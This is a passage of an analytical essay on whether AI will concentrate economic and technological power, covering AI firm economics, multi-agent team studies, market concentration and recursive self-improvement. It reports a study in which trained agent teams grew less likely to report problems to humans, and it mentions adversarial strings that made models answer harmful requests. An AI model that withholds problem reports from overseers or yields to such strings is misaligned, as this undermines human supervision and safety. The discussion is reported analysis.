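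The early evidence comes largely from retail. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to instruct each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central managers came to decide what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest firms' share of American retail rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Across the economy, firms that invest more in information technology have also grown larger, more in sales than in number of employees. These trends fit the theory, but they began long before today's AI, and mergers and weaker enforcement of competition law may also have contributed.

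Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list reasons some decisions would stay local. People may remain better at handling rare cases or reading faces. Some machines, such as Mars rovers, have to act before a distant controller could respond. Nobody can write instructions that cover every event, so even an AI may need the authority to decide on the spot. Laws on competition, privacy and professional licensing can prevent centralisation, and people may want a human judge or therapist. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical reasons to apply to a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

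### How well teams of AI agents work together

Researchers have begun to measure coordination costs in teams of AI agents (here, language models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as web browsers). *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Both had the same tools and similar amounts of computation.

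| Task | One agent | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | about 55% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Teams of AI agents did well at financial analysis because the agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. In the computer game Minecraft, each step of the crafting task depended on the one before, so dividing the work mostly created unnecessary messages. Across all six types of task, teams did about as well as single agents on average, but they needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) to reach the same performance.

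*CooperBench* (2026) reports that two agents sharing a programming job succeeded 25 per cent of the time, about half as often as one agent doing the whole job. They failed to pass on useful information, broke commitments and misjudged what their partner would do. Agents can fail in these ways without having conflicting aims, so giving every worker the same aim would not necessarily prevent these failures.

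Both studies used models from 2025, and more recent work suggests that training can improve coordination. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a small company. One copy acted as chief executive and could hire up to eight others, and the training rewarded all of them for the group's result. On a test of advanced mathematical proofs, the nine-member company scored 39.0 per cent and a single copy scored 23.8 per cent. The company did better than a single copy on 12 of 16 benchmarks, though not on the coding ones. Two other models did worse as companies than alone on 12 of the 16.

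Much of the improvement came from using more computation. When a single copy could use as many tokens as the company, it achieved about four-fifths of the gain but took about three times as long, so the main benefit of adding workers was speed.

The copies also developed a hierarchy, even though they had the same parameters and the same reward. During training on software projects, the share of hired agents with lead roles rose from about 1 to 11 per cent. Agents with shared aims still have a reason to form a hierarchy, because it reduces the number of communication links they need. A group of 1,000 agents contains almost 500,000 pairs that might need to talk to each other, but it needs only 1,000 links if everyone communicates through a central coordinator.

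Engineers at the software company Cursor ran into the same problem with larger teams. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026) describes twenty agents of equal rank that shared a task list. They got only as much done as two or three agents would, because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the list. When Cursor removed this bottleneck, the agents still avoided difficult work. The engineers then separated planners from workers and added a judge that decided after each round whether to continue. Hundreds of agents could then work on one project, and they wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. They still needed periodic fresh starts to keep them from drifting away from their task, much like the workers in Shulman's superorganisms.

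Lin describes what went wrong but doesn't include a controlled comparison of the results. Other evidence suggests that very large teams can be useful. Zarov and colleagues note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

It is less clear how to organise such teams. In *OrgAgent* (2026), hierarchies generally did better than flat teams and single agents on reasoning tasks. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) describes an experiment with 25,000 tasks and teams of 4 to 256 agents, in which agents that chose their own roles outperformed designed hierarchies by 14 per cent. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), giving a manager the power to send work back increased token use by 51.5 per cent without improving quality. The studies used different tasks and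 designs, so they don't settle which structure is best, and none tested anything as complex as a real company.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

An organisation can check an answer by asking several of its members, but this helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. If N agents' answers have an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth

N/(1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

independent answers. With ρ = 0.5, thirty agents are worth about 1.9 independent answers, and a million are worth 2.

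Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured this in teams of up to thirty copies, mostly of small open-weight models. When the copies debated, seeing each other's answers and revising their own, thirty were worth about 1.2 independent answers on hard multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on mathematics problems. When they revised their mathematics answers without seeing the others', thirty were worth about 6. Mixing three families of models raised the limit for a debating team of any size to about 1.9 independent answers on the multiple-choice questions and 2.9 on the mathematics problems.

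Copies can also agree because they are all correct, so agreement isn't always a problem. The experiment had every copy answer the same question, so it is evidence about checking work, not dividing it. Still, a single false belief or security flaw could affect every copy in an organisation, much as one disease could spread through a supercolony of genetically similar ants.

An owner could reduce the risk of shared errors by using several different AI models, so this risk is a reason for variety among models but not necessarily among owners. But different models may not have exactly the same aims, and the organisation would then lose some of the advantage that Dai expected from copying.

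### Which costs would remain

AI would probably do most to reduce the costs of hiring, training and moving knowledge. It would remove the costs of conflicting aims only if all the copies of an AI wanted the same outcome, no matter which copy achieved it. If a firm tells every copy to increase its own department's output, the copies will compete for the same budget even though their instructions are identical. *AGIs as collectives* suggests that AIs in a group could start out identical and still have different goals that push the group in different directions.

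The owners would also have to check what the AI was doing. In safety tests by Zarov and colleagues, the agents nearly always refused to take harmful actions themselves. But in two of three scenarios, they became less likely to report problems to humans as training went on. This may have happened because the training didn't reward such reports, though the researchers didn't test this. If so, training copies to work well together could make them harder to supervise unless developers also reward them for reporting problems.

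Physical limits would remain too. If coordination makes up 20 per cent of a product's cost, even perfect coordination can cut the cost by only 20 per cent. Mines and power stations take years to build, and goods still have to be transported. These limits would slow an organisation's growth, but they wouldn't require separate owners, since one firm can own many mines and factories.

AI workers would not settle conflicts among the people they work for. Patel expects the principal-agent problem to get worse, because AI managers would know everything about a firm and shareholders would know almost nothing. Shareholders may also disagree with each other about how much risk to take. Two countries that put their economies under one AI would have to agree on whose instructions it followed. Dai's scenario largely avoids this problem, because the AI might serve a supreme leader or a small, closely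 coordinated group.

### Larger firms or a single firm?

As Coase noted, cheaper coordination can also make firms smaller, if market costs fall more than internal costs. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that AI will make large, integrated firms unnecessary, because specialised agents could work together through shared standards without belonging to the same company. In the earlier example, if AI halved the firm's internal costs but cut the cost of a market transaction from 10 to 3, the firm would shrink from 400 transactions to 200. *The Headless Firm* doesn't test its prediction against data on firm sizes, and it is too early to know which costs AI will reduce more.

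Even if AI makes much larger organisations efficient, it would not necessarily favour a single owner. If several competitors have equally good AI, they can all grow, and the result might be five giant firms instead of thousands of smaller ones. One of them could take over only if it had better AI, or if being larger still gave it an advantage over other giants.

Some advantages of size shrink as firms grow. Suppose an AI system costs $10 billion to develop. A firm with 1 billion sales has to recover $10 on each sale, and a firm with 2 billion has to recover $5. If they grow to 100 billion and 200 billion sales, they have to recover only 10 cents and 5 cents, so the larger firm's advantage falls from $5 to 5 cents per sale. Network effects and data may favour the largest firm for longer. Dai's example of a country that outcompetes the rest assumes that the others are unwilling to reorganise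 their economies in the same way. If several large countries did so, economies of scale alone would not determine which of them, if any, came to dominate.

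## Is today's AI field spreading out or concentrating?

The variety of AI systems and the number of companies that develop them need separate evidence, because a few giant organisations could use many kinds of AI, and thousands of small ones could all rent the same model.

### Why AI systems might diversify

Ecology suggests several reasons to expect many kinds of AI. If extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, a system with twice its rivals' resources may do only slightly better. Each system has limited computing power, so it can't be best at everything. A successful system creates work for others, such as checking its answers. Rivals and attackers also concentrate on whichever system is most common, so its advantage should shrink as it spreads.

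Some of these mechanisms do little to preserve variety. Diminishing returns keep followers close to the leader but don't give them a different role. Attackers who target common systems give rare ones an advantage only if the same attacks fail on the rare ones. But in 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of text that made freely downloadable models answer harmful requests, and many of the same strings also worked on commercial models such as ChatGPT.

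Limited budgets are a better reason to expect specialists. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI may first appear as a group of agents with complementary skills, none of them fully general. For a financial report, one agent could find company filings, another extract the figures, a third run code to analyse them, and a coordinator combine the results. The best models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Developers also add scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and guides each step. Scaffolding designed for one field can make an agent worse in others, which increases specialisation.

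Suppose a frontier model costs $1 per task, and a cheap model costs 5 cents and succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks. Trying the cheap model first and sending its failures to the frontier model costs an average of 25 cents per task, which saves 75 cents. If the frontier price falls to 10 cents, the average falls to 7 cents and the saving to 3 cents. Tomašev and colleagues expect specialised models to remain slightly cheaper even then. But if checking the cheap model's answers costs more than 3 cents per task, using the frontier model for everything is cheaper.

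### General models that overtake specialists

General models have repeatedly caught up with systems built for one field. In 2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2, a model tuned for medicine, scored 86.5 per cent on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Later that year, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reached 90.2 per cent with GPT-4, using carefully designed prompts but no extra medical training. In 2024 OpenAI built a version of its o1 model for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, and gave it a hand-designed strategy for choosing among its solutions. That version scored 213 points, while a later general model, o3, scored 396 on the same problems without the hand-designed strategy, enough for a gold medal.

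One reason is that extra knowledge takes up little room in a large model. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that language models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. A field with a billion bits of facts would then need 500 million parameters, or 0.05 per cent of a trillion-parameter model. The estimate comes from artificial facts, each repeated about 1,000 times in training, so rarer facts may take more room.

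Extra knowledge doesn't have to make a model much more expensive to run either, because many models use only some of their parameters at a time. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token. A developer also pays only once to teach a model a second profession, and every copy then has both. A doctor who also wants to be a lawyer has to study for years, and can then practice only one profession at a time.

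Some specialised programs, such as chess engines and those that predict the shapes of proteins, remain useful. But a general model can run these programs, so they may survive as its tools instead of competing with it.

### Many agents, few underlying models

Models from different companies are also less varied than you would expect from their number. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river or a weaver.

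These similarities probably arise because developers use much of the same web text and similar training methods, and sometimes train on the outputs of each other's models. Users can get more variety by giving models different instructions or data, so the studies may understate how differently AI agents behave in practice.

Small models have a niche because many customers won't pay for the best model, but one developer can serve several price tiers. In March 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-5.4 in four versions, which score 158, 156, 149 and 146 on an index of many benchmarks by the research group Epoch AI. The gaps between tiers are also temporary. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, from its cheaper line, scored 156.3 in May, almost the same as the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored in February. The tiers look more like one general method at several sizes than like different species.

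Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a particular kind of data, creates a niche if others can't get the data. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model on its own records. But when a better general model appears, the hospital can fine-tune that one instead. A better general model can replace its predecessor in thousands of different uses within months, whereas improvements in Lenski's flasks couldn't spread between lineages.

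The patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues describe could therefore contain millions of specialised agents that all run on a few underlying models. They accept that the agents may be copies of one base model and see this as an advantage, since copies are less likely to have conflicting aims. A wide variety of agents is therefore only weak evidence that many different companies control them.

### How close the leading developers are

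By late May 2026, four American developers had very similar scores on Epoch AI's index, and several Chinese ones were not far behind.

| Developer | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.2 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 |

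The uncertainty ranges of the top four overlap, so their order could easily be wrong. The lead also changes hands. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead on a different index, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

Computing power is less evenly divided. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each of five American developers was using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalent Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The estimates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are too uncertain to show which was using more.

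Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It estimates that Google alone held roughly a quarter of the total, or about 5 million H100 equivalents. On those figures, OpenAI used about 9 per cent of the world total, and the five developers together used about 30 per cent.

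Revenue is concentrated too, but the leader has changed. In 2025 OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. By October 2026 OpenAI was earning about $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a quarter. Financial Express's *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic earned $16.96 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI's large lead evidently didn't protect it from a rival with a similar product.

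### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Competition also comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Raschka measures how far each one lags behind closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag on release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
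| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

The first model in the table is from 2024 and the last two are from November and December 2026, so these lags show no clear trend. Other measures give similar or somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months in the first part of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

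The true lag may be longer, because developers can use a model privately for months before they release it. Downloading a model is also much easier than running it. Kimi K3 is about 1.5 terabytes, and one recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most firms would have to rent access to it from a cloud company, although they could choose among several.

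Open-weight models still limit what the leaders can charge for older abilities. The price of GPT-4-level performance fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. The software organisation Mozilla attributes much of the fall to open models, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.

Chinese developers make most of the leading open-weight models, and their low prices attract businesses. When Kimi K3 reached the top of a widely watched ranking of coding models, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, argued against slowing US AI development with excessive regulation, NDTV reports. Still, Mozilla found that 73 per cent of large enterprises had adopted closed models, compared with 57 per cent for open ones, according to Business Standard.

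Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, is the highest-scoring American open-weight model. It scored 323 on the index that Raschka uses, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. A developer can therefore enter the market without matching the leaders. But Amazon is one of the world's largest companies and has its own data centres, so its entry is little evidence that a small firm could do the same.

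### Why followers stay close

Copying a model's abilities costs much less than developing them the first time. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model to reproduce a strong model's answers. The weaker model learns from finished solutions, so it doesn't need to find them by trial and error. In 2025 DeepSeek trained smaller models made by Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model. One of the resulting models, with 32 billion parameters, outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks.

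Leading developers try to prevent rivals from distilling their models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Developers can block such accounts and hide a model's reasoning, but they can't hide the answers they sell. They could stop distillation more reliably by keeping their best models for internal use, but they would lose the revenue from selling access to them.

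Employees also carry ideas between companies. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for its new laboratory in 2025. California, where many of these companies are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that prevent employees from joining a competitor.

These routes keep followers near the frontier, but distillation alone rarely takes them past it. A follower that relies heavily on distillation also depends on the leader to keep selling access to its models.

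### How many developers the market can support

Training a frontier model is very expensive, but serving one more customer costs comparatively little. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued in 2023 that the most capable models therefore tend towards natural monopoly, like the water company in the earlier example. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), they describe fierce competition today but expect economies of scale and scope in computing power, data and talent to favour concentration.

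Suppose customers pay developers $300 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend $50 billion a year on research and training to stay at the frontier. At most six developers can break even. If the cost of staying at the frontier doubles each year while the surplus over running costs grows by half, that maximum falls to four developers after one year, three after two years, two after three years and one after four years. If instead the surplus doubles and the cost grows by half, the maximum rises to eight after one year.

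It is unclear which case is closer to reality. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times as high as a year earlier, while its computing and infrastructure expenses were about four times as high, according to Financial Express. Some of that revenue may have come at competitors' expense, but *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue still rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August. The figure it used for OpenAI may have been too high. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, so slower growth could quickly become a problem.

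Customers' data could also push the market towards one developer. If a model with more users gets more data to learn from, it improves and attracts still more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents an economic model in which several firms keep competing if this loop is weak, but one takes the whole market if it is strong enough. Anthropic's growth suggests that the loop has been fairly weak so far, since OpenAI lost its lead in revenue despite having far more users.

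### Which layers are concentrated

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares how concentrated the layers of the industry are, using a standard index that adds up the squares of competitors' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American regulators consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it.

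| Layer | Score | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |

By this measure, the market for models looks competitive, but the supply of chips doesn't. Three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory, the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90 per cent of advanced chip packaging, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

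The score for models is based on tokens processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace that mainly serves software developers, and a score based on revenue can look very different. Chinese models accounted for about 66 per cent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, but closed models took 96 per cent of the revenue there between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received 89 per cent of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups. Even if the two companies split that share equally, the group of 34 would score nearly 4,000. This excludes Google and other large companies, so the score for the whole market would probably be lower.

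Counting competitors can also make them seem more independent than they are. *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026) describes three companies that supply Anthropic with computing power, invest in it, sell its models and offer competing ones. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon. These ties could let a cloud company favour its own models, but they also give it a reason to keep Anthropic in business.

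*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) draws on reports of investments, partnerships and sales among thousands of organisations. The most connected tenth of companies accounted for 80 per cent of the ties between companies, and concentration has risen even as more companies have joined. The researchers began their search with 36 model developers and counted ties regardless of their value, so the results are a better guide to which companies are most connected than to which have the most power.

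Electricity is also a bottleneck. In the United States, a new power station typically waits about five years to connect to the grid, according to Akimitsu. The delay favours companies that already have data centres and power contracts, although it also slows their expansion.

A monopoly in chipmaking equipment doesn't by itself lead to a monopoly in AI. ASML and TSMC earn more if several customers compete for what they make, and neither develops frontier models. But scarce chips could help one developer win if it bought most of the supply or a government directed the supply to it.

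### Why a close race doesn't settle the outcome

Today's field could stay crowded if knowledge keeps leaking and demand grows faster than the cost of training. If costs grow faster, most developers could drop out even though their models are nearly as good as the leader's. The number of American carmakers fell from a peak of more than 250 around 1909 to fewer than ten by 1941.

The gap in ability between a leader and a follower can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If the follower is always four months behind and the leader's abilities double every year, the leader stays about 26 per cent ahead. If the leader's abilities start to double every two months, the same four-month lag will leave it four times as capable as the follower.

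## Could a small lead in AI grow into permanent dominance?

A lead of a few months could become far more valuable if AI speeds up its own improvement. Developers already use their models to write code, run experiments and suggest new training methods. A better model does this work better, so the next one arrives sooner. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that some people use the term for any such feedback and others only for research that no longer needs people. The greatest threat to rivals would be a loop that keeps accelerating without extra people or chips.

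### When progress speeds itself up

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI and nobody adds hardware. Better software still increases the research effort, because the same chips can run more AI researchers or smarter ones. But the easiest discoveries come first, so each further improvement takes more effort. The parameter r compares these two effects, and is the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

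If A is software capability and R is cumulative effort, both starting at 1, then A = R^r. The AI systems add effort in proportion to their capability, so

dR/dt = k·R^r

which is the basic growth equation with r as its exponent. Each doubling of capability takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. With r = 1/2, each takes twice as long as the last, so progress fades. With r = 2, each takes only 71 per cent as long. If the first doubling takes three months, capability reaches infinity on paper after about ten months.

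Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a historical example of r above 1. Over the long run, doubling the number of people more than doubled output, because more people also had more ideas about how to farm. The next doubling of the population therefore came sooner.

Nobody knows whether r is above 1 for AI. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, put it at about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. One way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that efficiency and effort both triple every year, which gives a ratio of 1. But it also cites estimates of software progress that range from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training small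 models, to tenfold for the whole process. If effort still tripled, those figures would give ratios of about 0.4 and 2.1.

The figures for effort are no more reliable. Developers hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced the gains. If the count of researchers includes academics, effort has grown more slowly and the estimate of r rises. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) attributes much of the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models.

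Even an r above 1 guarantees acceleration only if doubling software capability also doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the effect of capability on research effort separately, using Epoch AI's capability index. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the index. If r is 1, research effort must double with each doubling of efficiency to keep progress steady, or grow by roughly 15 per cent per point.

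In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, so productivity rose 9 per cent per point, and a doubling of efficiency would raise effort by a little under half. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gains, so the loop was too weak to sustain itself over that period. But the gain per point seems to be rising, and two of them write in METR's note that they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar condition, under which AI could cross the threshold without reaching any particular level of intelligence.

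### What a lag of a few months is worth

If two developers double their AI's capability at the same steady rate, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

A three-month lag gives a ratio of 2 with three-month doublings and about 90 with two-week doublings. In both cases the ratio stays constant.

Acceleration changes this. In the table, the leader's first doubling takes three months, and the follower goes through the same stages three months later.

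| Months since the leader started | Leader's ratio if r = 1/2 | If r = 1 | If r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 12 |

With r = 2, the leader has 68 times its starting capability by month 9 and the follower has about 6 times, even though the follower has made no mistakes and is still only three months behind.

The lead could still be temporary. Once the leader's software is as good as its hardware allows, it stops improving, and a follower with similar hardware reaches the same point three months later. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to use those months to gain something followers can't copy, such as most of the world's chips or the power to stop their research. The table also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Distilling the leader's models and hiring its staff would shorten the follower's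 lag, unless the leader kept its best models and methods to itself.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge concludes that a lead can run away only if the self-improvement loop's doubling time is much shorter than the time separating competitors, which he doubts. Training a successor commonly takes three to six months, so a developer three months ahead might complete one cycle before its rival reaches the leader's starting point. Training also has diminishing returns, since each equal reduction in a model's prediction errors takes a larger increase in computing power. New chips and power supplies take months or years to arrive, however quickly an AI can think.

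Millidge leans only weakly towards the view that AI would improve itself slowly, because an AI might learn new skills while it works, as people do, instead of waiting for the next training run. It could also rewrite the software around the model, such as its tools and instructions, within hours. He doesn't know how far either kind of improvement could go.

### The argument over a fast takeoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about advanced AI, had argued the opposite in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He thought a single project could go from modest ability to overwhelming superiority before anyone else could respond, because an AI that found a better way to think could use it to find the next improvement. Human brains are similar in design to chimpanzee brains and only about three or four times as large, yet people dominate the planet. Yudkowsky inferred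 from this that small improvements in a mind's design can have enormous effects.

He also expected an AI to think at roughly the speed of a computer's processor, which performs billions of steps a second. Millidge replies that today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens a second, because each token requires an enormous number of calculations.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described the speed at which a system improves as the effort put into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. Once the AI supplies most of that effort, each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next. If the process took days or weeks, it would probably be over before a rival a few months behind had begun, and one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. If it took decades, rivals would have time to copy the leader, so Bostrom thought it more likely that there would be several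 powerful projects.

Hanson replied that powerful technologies usually combine many small improvements from many places. A project that works alone has to outpace everyone who shares. If it does 5 per cent of the world's AI research and the others pool their results, it must be 19 times as productive per unit of effort just to keep up. Hanson also noted that farming and industry each made the world economy grow far faster without leaving one tribe or country in control of everything.

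Events since then have supported parts of both views. Progress has taken thousands of researchers and vast numbers of chips, as Hanson would have expected, and several developers have stayed close in capability. But general models have overtaken many specialised ones, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. Hanson's calculation depends on developers sharing results, and the leading developers publish much less about their methods than they did in 2008. If 20 otherwise equal developers each kept all their results secret, one could pull ahead by being only slightly more productive than the others.

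### Signs of acceleration in 2026

METR spent 11 weeks examining confidential data at Anthropic. It found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that Anthropic attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration in its models' improvement to AI, but found that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. The 80 per cent figure is hard to check because, as the podcast host Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public version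 of its findings.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even if Claude finished its 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would go only about 1.35 times as fast. That is less than METR's figure, so much of the acceleration probably came from AI helping people with work they still led. Claude's share could also keep rising without widening Anthropic's lead, if rivals' models were taking over research just as quickly.

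Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, which suggests a faster cycle than the three to six months Millidge described. But training runs can overlap, so each model may not have helped design the next.

OpenAI has published a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how poorly a model predicts unseen text before any training for particular tasks, so lower is better. On OpenAI's own code, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing major new results in mathematics. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 to 2025, although standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown.

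OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes this sevenfold acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only a smaller part to automation. The earlier period was also unusually slow by this measure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when most progress came from later stages of training. He also mentions, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may partly reflect how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models and that a burst of discoveries in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

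If Anthropic kept up its new pace for a year while a rival continued at the old one, Anthropic's lead would grow by nearly a year of progress at the old pace. But OpenAI's models also began to improve faster in 2026, which is a reason to doubt that this is happening. The two companies used different measures, however, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that other developers have not published comparable losses. The evidence that progress has sped up is therefore much better than the evidence about whether the gap between the leaders is widening.

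Comparisons of released models may also miss a growing gap. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when its unreleased models are included. But rivals may also have better models that they haven't released.

### Chips, experiments and power

AI can write more code than a developer has chips to test. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If the number of AI researchers grew a hundredfold and the chips for experiments did not, most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested.

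They might get round this by choosing experiments better or running smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 for evidence. In one version of their model, research labour could replace computing power fairly easily, but in the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier models, progress needed both. The data aren't enough to determine which version is right.

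Progress can also stall on whatever AI doesn't improve. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each cost $50 million, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, so efficiency doesn't quite double. Further progress on the same step could save at most another $500,000. Some algorithmic improvements also work only in very large training runs, so a developer may need more chips before it can benefit from them.

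More chips need more electricity and data centres. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

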